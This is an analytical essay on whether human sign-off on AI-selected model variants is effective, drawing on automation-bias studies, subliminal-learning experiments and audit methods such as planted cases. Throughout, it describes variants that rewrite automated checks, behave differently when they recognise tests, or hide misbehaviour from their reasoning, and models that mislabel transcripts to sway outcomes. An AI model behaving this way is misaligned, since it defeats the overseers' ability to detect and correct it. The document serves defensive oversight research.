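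In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result by saying that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own grade. If she is right, an AI that rejects 95 percent of candidates may look competent for that reason alone, and reviewers may trust its approvals more than they should.

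### Clinicians who ignored good advice

People can also trust AI too little. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical studies. They count 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. Most of the AI systems were simulated, and the researchers had set their accuracy in advance.

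Across the four studies, the final diagnosis agreed with the AI in 79 percent of cases, but the clinicians changed their minds in only about 8 percent. In most cases of agreement, they had already reached the same diagnosis before the AI gave its advice, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that people are following the system.

Campagner and colleagues then measured two kinds of mistake. The automation bias score compares how often clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice with how often they rightly ignored wrong advice. The self-anchoring score compares how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice with how often they switched to the correct one. A score well above 1 indicates a bias.

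| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Agreement with AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All | | | 79% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Overall, wrong advice misled clinicians in about 16 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and correct advice failed to persuade them in about two thirds of the cases where they had started with the wrong one (author's calculations from the scores). In these studies, people ignored good advice much more readily than they accepted bad advice.

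The radiologists who read the knee scans ignored the AI most, but this may have been less of a mistake than the score suggests. They were 79 percent accurate without help, and the AI was 80 percent accurate. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, the AI was right in about 52 percent of their disagreements (author's calculation), so a radiologist with no other information had almost nothing to gain by switching to the AI's answer.

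The order of events probably explains part of the difference from the pilots. The clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which gave them an opinion to defend. The hypothetical reviewer sees each variant only because the AI has recommended it, and may never form an independent opinion.

### When following the AI is correct

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational if it reliably outperforms people at a task they can't verify. But even when a reviewer is right to defer in nearly every disagreement, deferring can remove the whole benefit of the review.

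Suppose again that 5 of the 500 recommended variants are dangerous, so 99 percent of the selecting AI's recommendations are correct. A reviewer examines all 500 and judges each correctly 90 percent of the time. On average, the reviewer will object to 4.5 dangerous variants and 49.5 acceptable ones. The AI is right in 92 percent of these 54 disagreements. A reviewer who always deferred to the AI would be right on 99 percent of the variants instead of 90 percent, but would catch none of the dangerous ones. Rejecting all 54 is still better than deferring if a dangerous variant does more than 11 times as much harm as losing an acceptable one (author's calculations).

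This reviewer would learn the wrong lesson from experience. If they later found out the truth about each variant they had rejected, they would see that they had been wrong 11 times out of 12, and most people would then become more hesitant to object. Romeo and Conti note the same paradox in earlier research, in which more accurate automation led users to trust it more and check it less. A developer that judges reviewers by how often they are right would add to the pressure not to object.

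Reviewers sometimes defer to a recommendation to protect themselves, even when they have little trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Similarly, a reviewer can point to the selecting AI's score after approving a bad variant, but has to defend the decision alone after rejecting a good one.

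### What expertise protects against

Expertise offers limited protection against these errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. In a 1998 study of pilots, by contrast, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

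The heart-trace study analysed by Campagner and colleagues may explain why the results differ. Novices who received AI advice without an explanation changed their answers in about a quarter of cases, always to match the AI's advice, while experts rarely did. The novices also gained the most from the advice. Expertise made people keep their own answer, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. Expertise can't help someone who hasn't looked at the evidence, which may be why experience did not protect the pilots from omissions.

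The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers in the experiment who were younger than 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. Monash Business School presents this as a striking finding about who is most likely to defer. Goulas and colleagues are more careful, because some groups' confidence intervals overlap.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that people check more critically when they put more effort into verification, and that explanations from the AI are often not enough. They also report that automation bias depends on professional expertise and on how well people understand AI. They selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance and excluded studies of general trust that addressed neither, so the review can show what increases or reduces over-reliance,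 but not whether it is more common than under-reliance.

No reviewer of model dispositions has the kind of expertise a radiologist has. Radiologists can learn from later scans and operations whether they were right, but a person who approves a deceptive variant may never find out, and so can't improve with practice in the same way.

### Losing the skill to object

Reviewers may also lose their skills. Jovchevski and colleagues describe skill loss through disuse as extensively documented in aviation, medicine and other high-stakes fields, along with a related problem in which people who depend on decision aids never develop advanced skills. This evidence concerns people who used to do the work themselves, and nobody appears to have measured skill loss among people who review AI models.

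The hypothetical reviewer would get very little practice at spotting dangerous variants. If 5 of the 500 variants are dangerous each month and the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of them, they find one about every six weeks (author's calculation). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between tasks. To work without AI, this reviewer would compare some variants using the raw test results before seeing the selecting AI's scores.

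### From commands and scans to models

The company studied by He and colleagues is the closest match to the hypothetical developer because its reviewers were employees who examined their own company's work over many months, under pressure to keep up. The finding most likely to apply to choosing among models is therefore that these reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful review, although a different company might hire more reviewers or slow down.

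Variant reviewers are likely to show a similar decline over a long session, but not of the same size. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each variant gets through 40 in an eight-hour day and would not reach the fiftieth until the second day (author's calculation). Anthropic's testers made all their decisions in a single session, so their results don't show whether a night's rest restores attention. A reviewer who hurries through 200 variants in an afternoon is in much the same position as the testers.

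The most important difference is the evidence available to the reviewer. Anthropic's testers could read the dangerous command, the teachers had a list of correct answers, and the pilots had instruments that contradicted the checklist. A reviewer may receive nothing that shows a variant's tendency to mislead users. Even a fully attentive reviewer could then have a lower catch rate than the testers, and rest or training in scepticism would not raise it.

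Under-reliance probably carries over least. The clinicians ignored good advice because they had already formed an opinion, and a reviewer who starts from the AI's recommendation hasn't. A developer could change this by having reviewers judge some variants before they see the score, but mistaken rejections would probably increase too.

Even the highest of these catch rates would be too low for rare and serious defects. If a month's shortlist contains 5 dangerous variants and the reviewer has a 13.6 percent chance of catching each one, there is a 48 percent chance that all five pass. At 60 percent, the rate in the 34-person experiment, that chance falls to 1 percent, but at least one still passes in 92 percent of such months. To stop all five in at least half of those months, the reviewer would need a catch rate of about 87 percent (author's calculations, assuming each catch is independent).

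## What the reviewer cannot see in a selection rationale

A reviewer can reach a catch rate of 87 percent only if something in the file distinguishes the 5 dangerous variants from the other 495. The hypothetical reviewer's file contains a score and the selecting AI's written rationale for recommending the variant. Both are summaries and can omit the facts that would reveal a disposition.

### From behaviour to a paragraph

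A variant's disposition covers what it would do in every situation it might meet, but a test samples only a few of those situations. If a variant sabotages one task in 1,000, a test of 200 random tasks has an 82 percent chance of containing no sabotage (author's calculation). If the sabotage depends on a condition that the test never includes, a longer test of the same kind won't find it.

Test results leave out more information, because a pass or a fail doesn't show what the variant did to get that result. The full log of its actions shows this, if the developer keeps it.

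The aggregate score then combines the results, so a good result on one test can make up for a bad one on another. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used limits this but doesn't prevent it. Closing 90, 90 and 30 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gives the same score as closing 62 percent on each (author's calculation). If the 30 percent was for honesty, a reviewer who sees only the aggregate score can't see that weak result.

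The score also predicts quality less well within the shortlist than among all the candidates. Suppose differences in quality explain 90 percent of the variation in scores among the 10,000 variants, and luck explains the rest. Among the top 500, which all have high scores, the score accounts for only about 55 percent of the variation in quality (author's calculation, assuming normal distributions).

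The rationale restates the score in words. Unless the selecting AI has gone back to the logs, the rationale adds no evidence beyond the score, although it may appear to.

### Two variants with the same file

Suppose variants A and B each attempt the same 1,000 programming tasks. Variant A solves 900 and reports that it couldn't solve the other 100. Variant B solves 860, fails 100, and passes the other 40 by rewriting the automated checks. Both score 90 percent. The selecting AI writes the same rationale for both: the variant passes 90 percent of tasks, shows no loss of general ability, and belongs on the shortlist.

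If the cut-off is 88 percent, an honest variant with B's real ability would score 86 percent and miss the shortlist. Variant B is therefore on the shortlist only because of the tendency that the reviewer would want to reject. The file doesn't show this tendency, but the logs would, because they record the 40 rewritten checks.

A variant C could behave exactly like A on all 1,000 tasks, and produce the same logs, but rewrite checks on tasks that don't resemble the test. A reviewer with unlimited time could tell A from B, but could not tell A from C using any record of this test.

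### When the stated reason isn't the cause

The rationale for variant B is accurate but incomplete. A rationale can also include reasons that had little influence on the recommendation.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged 48 start-up proposals against five criteria. For each criterion, the model wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. The researchers stress that this reasoning is not a record of how the model reached its decision. The model generates plausible text, which influences the percentage that follows, and the same prompt can produce a different verdict on another run.

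The explanation left out part of the reason a proposal failed. A proposal needed at least 75 percent on each criterion. Lane and colleagues chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. A proposal with 74 percent on any criterion failed because of that choice, whatever weaknesses the explanation listed. At the hypothetical developer, the variant ranked 501st misses the shortlist because there are 500 places, and a rationale about its quality would leave this out.

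If the selecting AI calculates a score and then has a language model explain it, the explanation can't have influenced the score. An explanation written before the score may have influenced it, but other features of the variant could still have had more influence. A developer can test a stated reason by removing the feature it mentions and scoring the variant again. If the rationale lists careful error handling as a strength and the score stays the same without it, the error handling doesn't explain the recommendation.

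Showing the reviewer the model's full reasoning instead of a summary would help only if that reasoning is candid. Penalties can teach a model to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning, as in the experiment that Lo and Zhao cite. Training the selecting AI on reviewers' approvals could distort its rationales in a similar way.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

A reviewer who also reads a variant's training data can still miss a trait the variant learned from it. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to that trait, which they call subliminal learning.

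In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with smaller models. They instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as the wolf, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without showing it the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent under the model's default settings.

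Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a love of wolves. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher through numbers, computer code and written reasoning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training often makes traits related to the teacher's more likely too, so a check for the teacher's exact trait could miss part of what the student picked up.

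Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues consider it an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect depended on the addition's size, called its rank. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass on at any rank they tried. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

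It's unclear whether subliminal learning requires LoRA in every model, because Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, through a training service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that the service is no longer available, so outsiders can't repeat those runs to find out. The study therefore uses two small open models and ten animals. It compares each student with a control student trained on data from a model without the trait, which separates the effect of the trait from the effect of training on numbers. Even if LoRA is necessary, that offers limited reassurance, because a developer that makes 10,000 variants a month has a strong financial reason to use it.

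The teacher and student probably also have to be closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between two different models, Qwen and OLMo, in both directions. The largest increase was 1.3 percentage points, and several preferences became rarer. This limit protects a developer that trains on another company's outputs more than one that trains on its own. The hypothetical developer's variants probably descend from a few base models, so most of its possible teachers and students are closely related.

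Rewriting the training data doesn't reliably prevent the transfer. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), students still acquired the trait in many configurations after the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the training data. Freezing some of the student's layers during training only partly reduced the transfer, and freezing more layers made the student learn its intended task less well. A modified training method called liminal training reduced the transfer substantially. Results varied widely by model and animal, and some traits moved in the opposite direction.

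Which model produced the data can matter more to a reviewer than the data itself. A rationale that describes a training set as "filtered number sequences" may be correct and still omit the important fact that the sequences were generated by a badly behaved model related to the one being trained.

### Clean results from a variant that misbehaves elsewhere

Variant C passes because it behaves differently when a situation resembles a test. A model that can recognise a test could do this deliberately, but a model can also do it without any intention or awareness.

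In one of the wolf experiments, Nief and colleagues trained a student with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that identified it as ChatGPT. When they asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, 97.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves. Under Qwen's default prompt, 0.9 percent did, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. An evaluator who used only the default prompt would have concluded that training had made the student less likely to mention wolves.

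The experiment shows how completely a small change of context can hide a strong disposition, although the preference was created in a laboratory and the two prompts were not a test and a real task. A developer that runs every test under one standard prompt and then deploys the model under many others risks missing such a disposition.

Deliberate recognition of tests would add another problem, because selection would favour it. Suppose two variants both misbehave in 10 percent of the situations they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. The first recognises half of all tests and the second recognises 90 percent. In 200 test tasks, the first misbehaves about ten times and the second about twice. If the developer rejects any variant with more than five incidents, the first has about a 6 percent chance of passing and the second about a 98 percent chance (author's calculations).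 Both behave the same in real use, so the rule favours the second only because it recognises more tests.

A reviewer who relies on the same results strengthens this selection. In the terms of Lo and Zhao's model, a variant that recognises 90 percent of tests is a display variant with very little disadvantage.

New tests only partly solve this problem. The results on unseen benchmarks in the experiment by Chen and colleagues are good evidence that the best methods hadn't merely fitted the familiar ones, but a variant could still recognize an unfamiliar benchmark as a test. To catch variant C, the developer would need tasks that the variant can't distinguish from its normal work, such as tasks taken from real use.

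### What a written rationale does to agreement

Besides leaving out something important, the rationale can change how the reviewer judges the available evidence.

Lane and colleagues measured this in their start-up experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 proposals should advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the AI's verdicts alone, or with its verdicts and written rationales. They always had the complete proposal, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each one. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the AI's verdict.

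| AI's verdict | Without seeing AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject, objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject, subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

*The AI-assisted figures in the last two rows are the author's calculations from the regression results of Lane and colleagues.*

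Seeing the AI's verdict raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding a rationale raised it by two more. For rejections, the rationale added about five points, and this effect came from the subjective criteria, where it added nearly 12. On objective criteria, which a screener could check against the proposal, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were about as susceptible as non-experts to the AI's rejections.

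More agreement would be welcome if it improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that screeners with AI outperformed those without it, but that those given rationales did no better than those given verdicts alone. Its abstract says screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with the AI, which appears to be the same increase of 19 percentage points.

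Rationales did the most harm when the AI had wrongly rejected a good proposal. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, explains in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners overrode the AI in 80 percent of these cases when they saw only its verdict, but in 40 percent when they also saw a rationale. The AI rejected only 28 proposals, so these percentages come from a small sample. A newer version of the paper, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), attributes the effect to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

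The hypothetical reviewer sees only favourable verdicts, so the row for passes is the most relevant, and there a rationale added nothing to the effect of the verdict. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that well-written rationales would make this reviewer approve more bad variants. It is better evidence about what could happen if a developer let a reviewer search the 9,500 rejected variants for good ones, since reading rationales for the rejections could make the reviewer less likely to approve those good variants.

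Model dispositions resemble the subjective criteria more than the objective ones. A reviewer can easily check whether a variant passed a test, but has to use judgement to decide whether it is honest in general, and screeners gave the AI's reasons the most weight on criteria that required judgement. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same happens with favourable verdicts about AI models.

Other experiments support the main point. Science to Startup summarises one in which written explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether these were right or wrong, without meaningfully improving accuracy. Exploratory results suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a *Nature Medicine* study of primary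 care physicians and laypeople also found that explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

### What more reading time would reveal

Some of these problems come from a lack of time. If each of variant B's logs takes a minute to read, a reviewer with 12 minutes can read 12 of the 900 logs for passed tasks, and has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one rewritten check. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to read about 64 logs, which would take just over an hour. Doing this for all 500 variants would take about 530 hours a month, so the developer would need five or six reviewers instead of one (author's calculations). That is expensive but possible, and software could search the logs for rewritten checks for much less.

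Spending more time on the rationale would help much less. A reviewer who reads variant B's paragraph for an hour still learns nothing about the 40 tasks. Lane and colleagues found some benefit from closer engagement, since screeners who clicked more often while considering an objective rejection were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale. Those screeners may have been checking the rationale's claims, but they may equally have already disagreed with the AI and been looking for support.

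However carefully reviewers read, they cannot tell A from C or detect the love of wolves in a list of numbers. In these cases, the developer has to produce different evidence by testing the variant under other prompts, comparing it with a control, or tracing which models generated its training data.

Reviewers may also leave available evidence unread. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system considered one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed the influence of race or gender. Many chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. More time wouldn't have changed this, because they had a reason to avoid the answer. A reviewer whose bonus depends on meeting a release date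 has a similar reason to avoid looking.

### Whether better explanations would help

If rationales are unreliable because they are only plausible text, explanations calculated from the model itself might be more reliable. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested these in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI system they had manipulated to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had contributed most to the AI's estimate, according to a standard method called SHAP.

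With trust and sense of responsibility held constant, people who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. But they also trusted the system more and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with following wrong advice. Together, these harmful effects came to 0.43 on a standardised scale, which outweighed the protective effect of −0.26.

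These figures measure how transparent the system seemed to people, as they rated it after completing the tasks. Someone who had followed the AI may have rated it as clear for that reason. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and seeing them had a correlation of 0.105 with being misled. In a sample of 200, one at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven (author's calculation). The study supports the claim that explanations can backfire, but it doesn't establish that these ones did.

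Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, offers a more direct way to detect dispositions. In the wolf experiments and others like them, Nief and colleagues traced much of an acquired preference to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Most of the effect disappeared when they switched off the trained addition at that word alone. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also gives a way to predict which traits will pass on. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. If the teacher's vector couldn't induce a trait, the trait didn't transfer through the number sequences either.

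These are real successes, and neither depends on a rationale. But the researchers knew which animal they were looking for, while a reviewer may not know which disposition a variant has picked up. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies traits passed down through successive models, uses a method that requires less advance knowledge. It calculates the average difference in internal activity between the teachers and the base model, and measures how far a student has moved in the same direction.

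A developer could use this method to check whether a variant had become more like a suspect ancestor, but only if the developer had kept that ancestor and knew which one to suspect. The reviewer would still have to work out whether the variant had inherited a preference for wolves or a habit of rewriting the checks.

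## How to test whether a sign-off has any effect

A developer's records show how many variants the reviewer rejected, how long each decision took and what reasons the reviewer gave. They don't show whether the reviewer can recognise a bad variant, because nobody knows which of the 500 recommended variants are bad. To find out, the developer needs to test the reviewer on variants whose disposition it already knows, or compare the results with what would have happened without the reviewer.

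### What the usual records can establish

A test of a sign-off should start with whether a rejection has any consequences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an approval step may only record a click that couldn't have changed the action that followed. It recommends tracing a proposed action through the whole system to see whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. A developer could apply the same test by rejecting one harmless model variant, then searching for copies of it and for later models trained on its outputs.

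The approval rate is informative mainly when a reviewer approves everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often people override a machine with how often the machine is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. The hypothetical reviewer passes this check, since they reject 3 percent of the variants and only 1 percent are dangerous, but all 15 rejections could be mistakes. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independent judgement. Because more rejections are not necessarily better, *Just AI Governance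 and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates.

Time per decision can rule out a proper review but can't prove one. A reviewer who approves a variant in 20 seconds hasn't read a log that takes a minute to read. The developer needs the time for each variant, because an average can hide quick approvals. An average of 12 minutes could mean 475 approvals at two minutes each and 25 examinations of more than three hours each (author's calculation).

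Written reasons are useful if they contain something the selecting AI's rationale left out, such as a detail from the logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. But a reviewer can decide first and write the reason afterwards, or give a well-informed reason for a wrong answer.

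### Planting variants with a known disposition

A planted case is a candidate with a known defect, put in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a similar option in its audit guidance *Human review*, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

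When the candidates are models, the defect has to be a disposition, so the developer has to train it in. The procedure below adapts a protocol from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) for testing AI judgement in science.

1. Take an ordinary variant that has passed independent checks, and keep it as a control.
2. Train a copy to have one known disposition, such as rewriting automated checks, and change as little else as possible.
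3. Confirm, with tests that the selecting AI doesn't run, that the copy has the disposition and the control doesn't.
4. Let the selecting AI score both and write its usual rationales. Copies that it rejects measure its own catch rate, and only those it recommends can test the reviewer.
5. Put the copy and the control in different parts of the queue without telling the reviewer, and record the answers, reasons and times.
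6. Withdraw the planted variant after the decision, before anyone copies it or trains on its outputs.

Anthropic has trained variants like these to test its own checks. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work. The standard pre-deployment audit caught all three, while the automated auditing agent on its own caught only one. Three cases are too few to establish the audit's catch rate, because the 95 percent interval extends down to 44 percent (author's calculation). The audit also examined models individually, which allows far more time for each than a reviewer with 500 variants has.

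Suppose the hypothetical reviewer catches 6 of 40 planted variants, a rate of 15 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 29 percent. Someone who rejected 3 percent of variants at random would catch six or more in only about one in a thousand such tests, so this reviewer does notice some of the planted variants (author's calculations).

The result doesn't show whether the reviewer catches enough self-directed variants to stop them from spreading. In the earlier model, where complying reduced a variant's copies by 10 percent, a reviewer with a 3 percent false rejection rate has to catch more than 12.7 percent of them. The interval includes values above and below that threshold. If the true catch rate is 15 percent, it would take more than 900 planted cases to distinguish it from 12.7 percent (author's calculations).

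Planted cases can also make the reviewer look better than they are. Planting 40 in one month would raise the share of bad variants from 1 percent to more than 8 percent, and a reviewer who keeps finding bad variants may start looking harder. Spreading the 40 over eight months reduces this problem but delays the result. A disposition that a developer trained in deliberately may also be cruder, and so easier to catch, than one that arose by accident. The catch rate therefore applies only to the kinds of defect the developer planted, and these should include some that are visible in the logs and some that appear only outside the test.

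### Poor sight or a high bar for rejection

A reviewer can have a low catch rate because they can't tell bad variants from good ones, or because they reject only when they are very sure. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It treats the reviewer's impression of a variant as a point on a scale of suspicion. Good and bad variants form two overlapping bell curves on this scale, and the reviewer rejects everything above a threshold.

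Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for curves of equal width. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For a 15 percent catch rate it gives −1.04, and for a 3 percent false rejection rate −1.88. Sensitivity is therefore about 0.84. If this reviewer saw one bad and one good variant side by side, they would find the bad one more suspicious about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The threshold is 1.46, which means the reviewer leans strongly towards approval, since zero would mean no preference for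 either answer (author's calculations).

The table compares this reviewer with one who also catches 15 percent of bad variants but wrongly rejects only one good variant in 1,000. The second reviewer's sensitivity is 2.05. Each row shows the share of bad variants each reviewer would catch if both set their thresholds to give the same false rejection rate.

| False rejection rate | Catch rate, sensitivity 0.84 | Catch rate, sensitivity 2.05 |
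|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 15% |
| 3% | 15% | 57% |
| 20% | 50% | 89% |
| 61% | 87% | 99% |

*Author's calculations.*

The second reviewer mainly needs to reject more variants. They can already recognise most bad ones, so the developer should find out what makes rejecting difficult, such as a release deadline or having to defend each rejection alone. Rejecting more would be the wrong fix for the first reviewer, who would have to reject about 300 good variants a month to reach the 87 percent catch rate calculated earlier. That reviewer needs higher sensitivity, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says can be limited by whether the relevant cues are accessible in time, whether the person can detect them, and the person's attention, motivation or training.

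A threshold that favours approval can also be the right one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, and that a person should be more willing to accept what a system has already classified as acceptable. When 1 percent of the shortlist is dangerous, the first reviewer's threshold is correct if a dangerous variant does about 29 times as much harm as a good one does good. If it does 200 times as much, the reviewer should reject far more often, which would catch about 90 percent of the dangerous variants but lose 66 percent of the good ones (author's calculations). Changing the threshold can't remove this trade-off, so a developer that finds it unacceptable has to improve the evidence.

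*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares a neutral condition with one that openly asks for an audit. Telling the reviewer that a batch contains defective variants will probably raise the catch rate, but if false rejections rise too, the reviewer may only have become stricter. An increase in sensitivity, the ability to tell defective variants from sound ones, would mean that the file contained useful evidence the reviewer hadn't been looking for.

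Anthropic's results on permission prompts do not show whether testers became worse at telling bad commands from ordinary ones or just refused less often. Their catch rate fell from 17 to 5 percent. If they refused 3 percent of ordinary commands throughout, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.93 to 0.24, but if those refusals fell from 3 to about 0.5 percent, their sensitivity did not change (author's calculations). A planted-case test therefore needs to include cases known to be good at every stage of a session. It needs many of them, because even 12 rejections among 400 such cases give a confidence interval of about 2 to 5 percent for the rejection rate.

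These estimates are rough because the interval for the catch rate alone allows a sensitivity from 0.41 to 1.33 (author's calculation), and the two curves may differ in width.

### A second decision without the recommendation

Planted cases measure what the reviewer catches, but not how much the selecting AI's recommendation influences their answers. To measure that, a second person decides on the same variants with the same logs and the same amount of time, but without seeing the AI's score, rank or rationale. The sample has to include variants the AI dropped, because someone who knows that every variant comes from the shortlist also knows what the AI recommended.

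The developer should decide at random, for each variant, which reviewer sees the recommendation. If one reviewer always saw it and the other never did, a difference between their decisions might only mean that one was stricter.

Suppose the reviewers judge 200 shortlisted variants this way and approve 97 percent with the recommendation and 85 percent without it. The difference of 12 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 17 points, so the recommendation is changing their answers (author's calculation). The developer can test whether it improves those answers by including planted cases and calculating sensitivity with and without the recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that AI support systems can shift how much evidence people require without changing overall performance.

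Simple agreement between two reviewers is almost useless as a test when approval rates are high, because two people who each approve 97 percent of variants at random will agree on about 94 percent of them. Shared rejections are more informative. If each reviewer rejects 15 of the same 500 variants at random, they will share 0.45 rejections on average, and the chance of sharing three or more is less than 1 percent (author's calculations).

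A smaller version of the test uses one reviewer, who records an answer before seeing the recommendation and may then change it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking what share of decisions have a recorded first answer and how often the person and the machine disagree. But recording an answer first also changes the reviewer's behaviour. The clinicians who committed to a diagnosis first often ignored good advice. This version therefore shows how a reviewer behaves after forming an opinion, which the hypothetical reviewer normally hasn't done.

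The sign-off can be nominal even if the recommendation has no influence, because both reviewers will miss a variant that misbehaves only outside the test.

### Replacing the reviewer with an automatic yes

The substitution test directly measures the effect of a sign-off on selection. It makes the comparison used to define effective approval, comparing the variants kept under the reviewer's real answers with those that would be kept if every answer were automatically yes.

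The developer already has both groups for one month, but comparing the 485 approved variants with the 15 rejected ones is more efficient. The rejections shift the average by 3 percent of the gap between those two groups. With groups of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about half a standard deviation in either direction, which corresponds to a shift of 0.015 standard deviations. A failure to find an effect means little without a margin like this. If the measured gap is zero, the developer can be fairly confident that the reviewer offsets at most about a fifth of the 0.07 shift in the earlier example (author's calculations, assuming an accurate measure).

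To look for rare defects, the developer should also test the 15 rejected variants in depth. If 5 variants on the shortlist were dangerous, 15 random rejections would include two or more of them less than 1 percent of the time (author's calculation). So if the tests find two dangerous variants, the reviewer probably recognised something about them. Finding out how many remain would require testing the other 485 just as thoroughly.

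The measure of dispositions has to be independent of the selecting AI. A variant that was selected because it fooled the AI's tests would fool them again if the developer reused them to judge the reviewer. The AI might also misreport results. Anthropic describes simulations, not real incidents, in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence downstream outcomes. The developer could have people read logs, or use tests that play no part in selection, and should hide the reviewer's answers from whoever does the scoring. If the measure can't distinguish planted variants from their controls, it can't show whether the reviewer removed the planted disposition.

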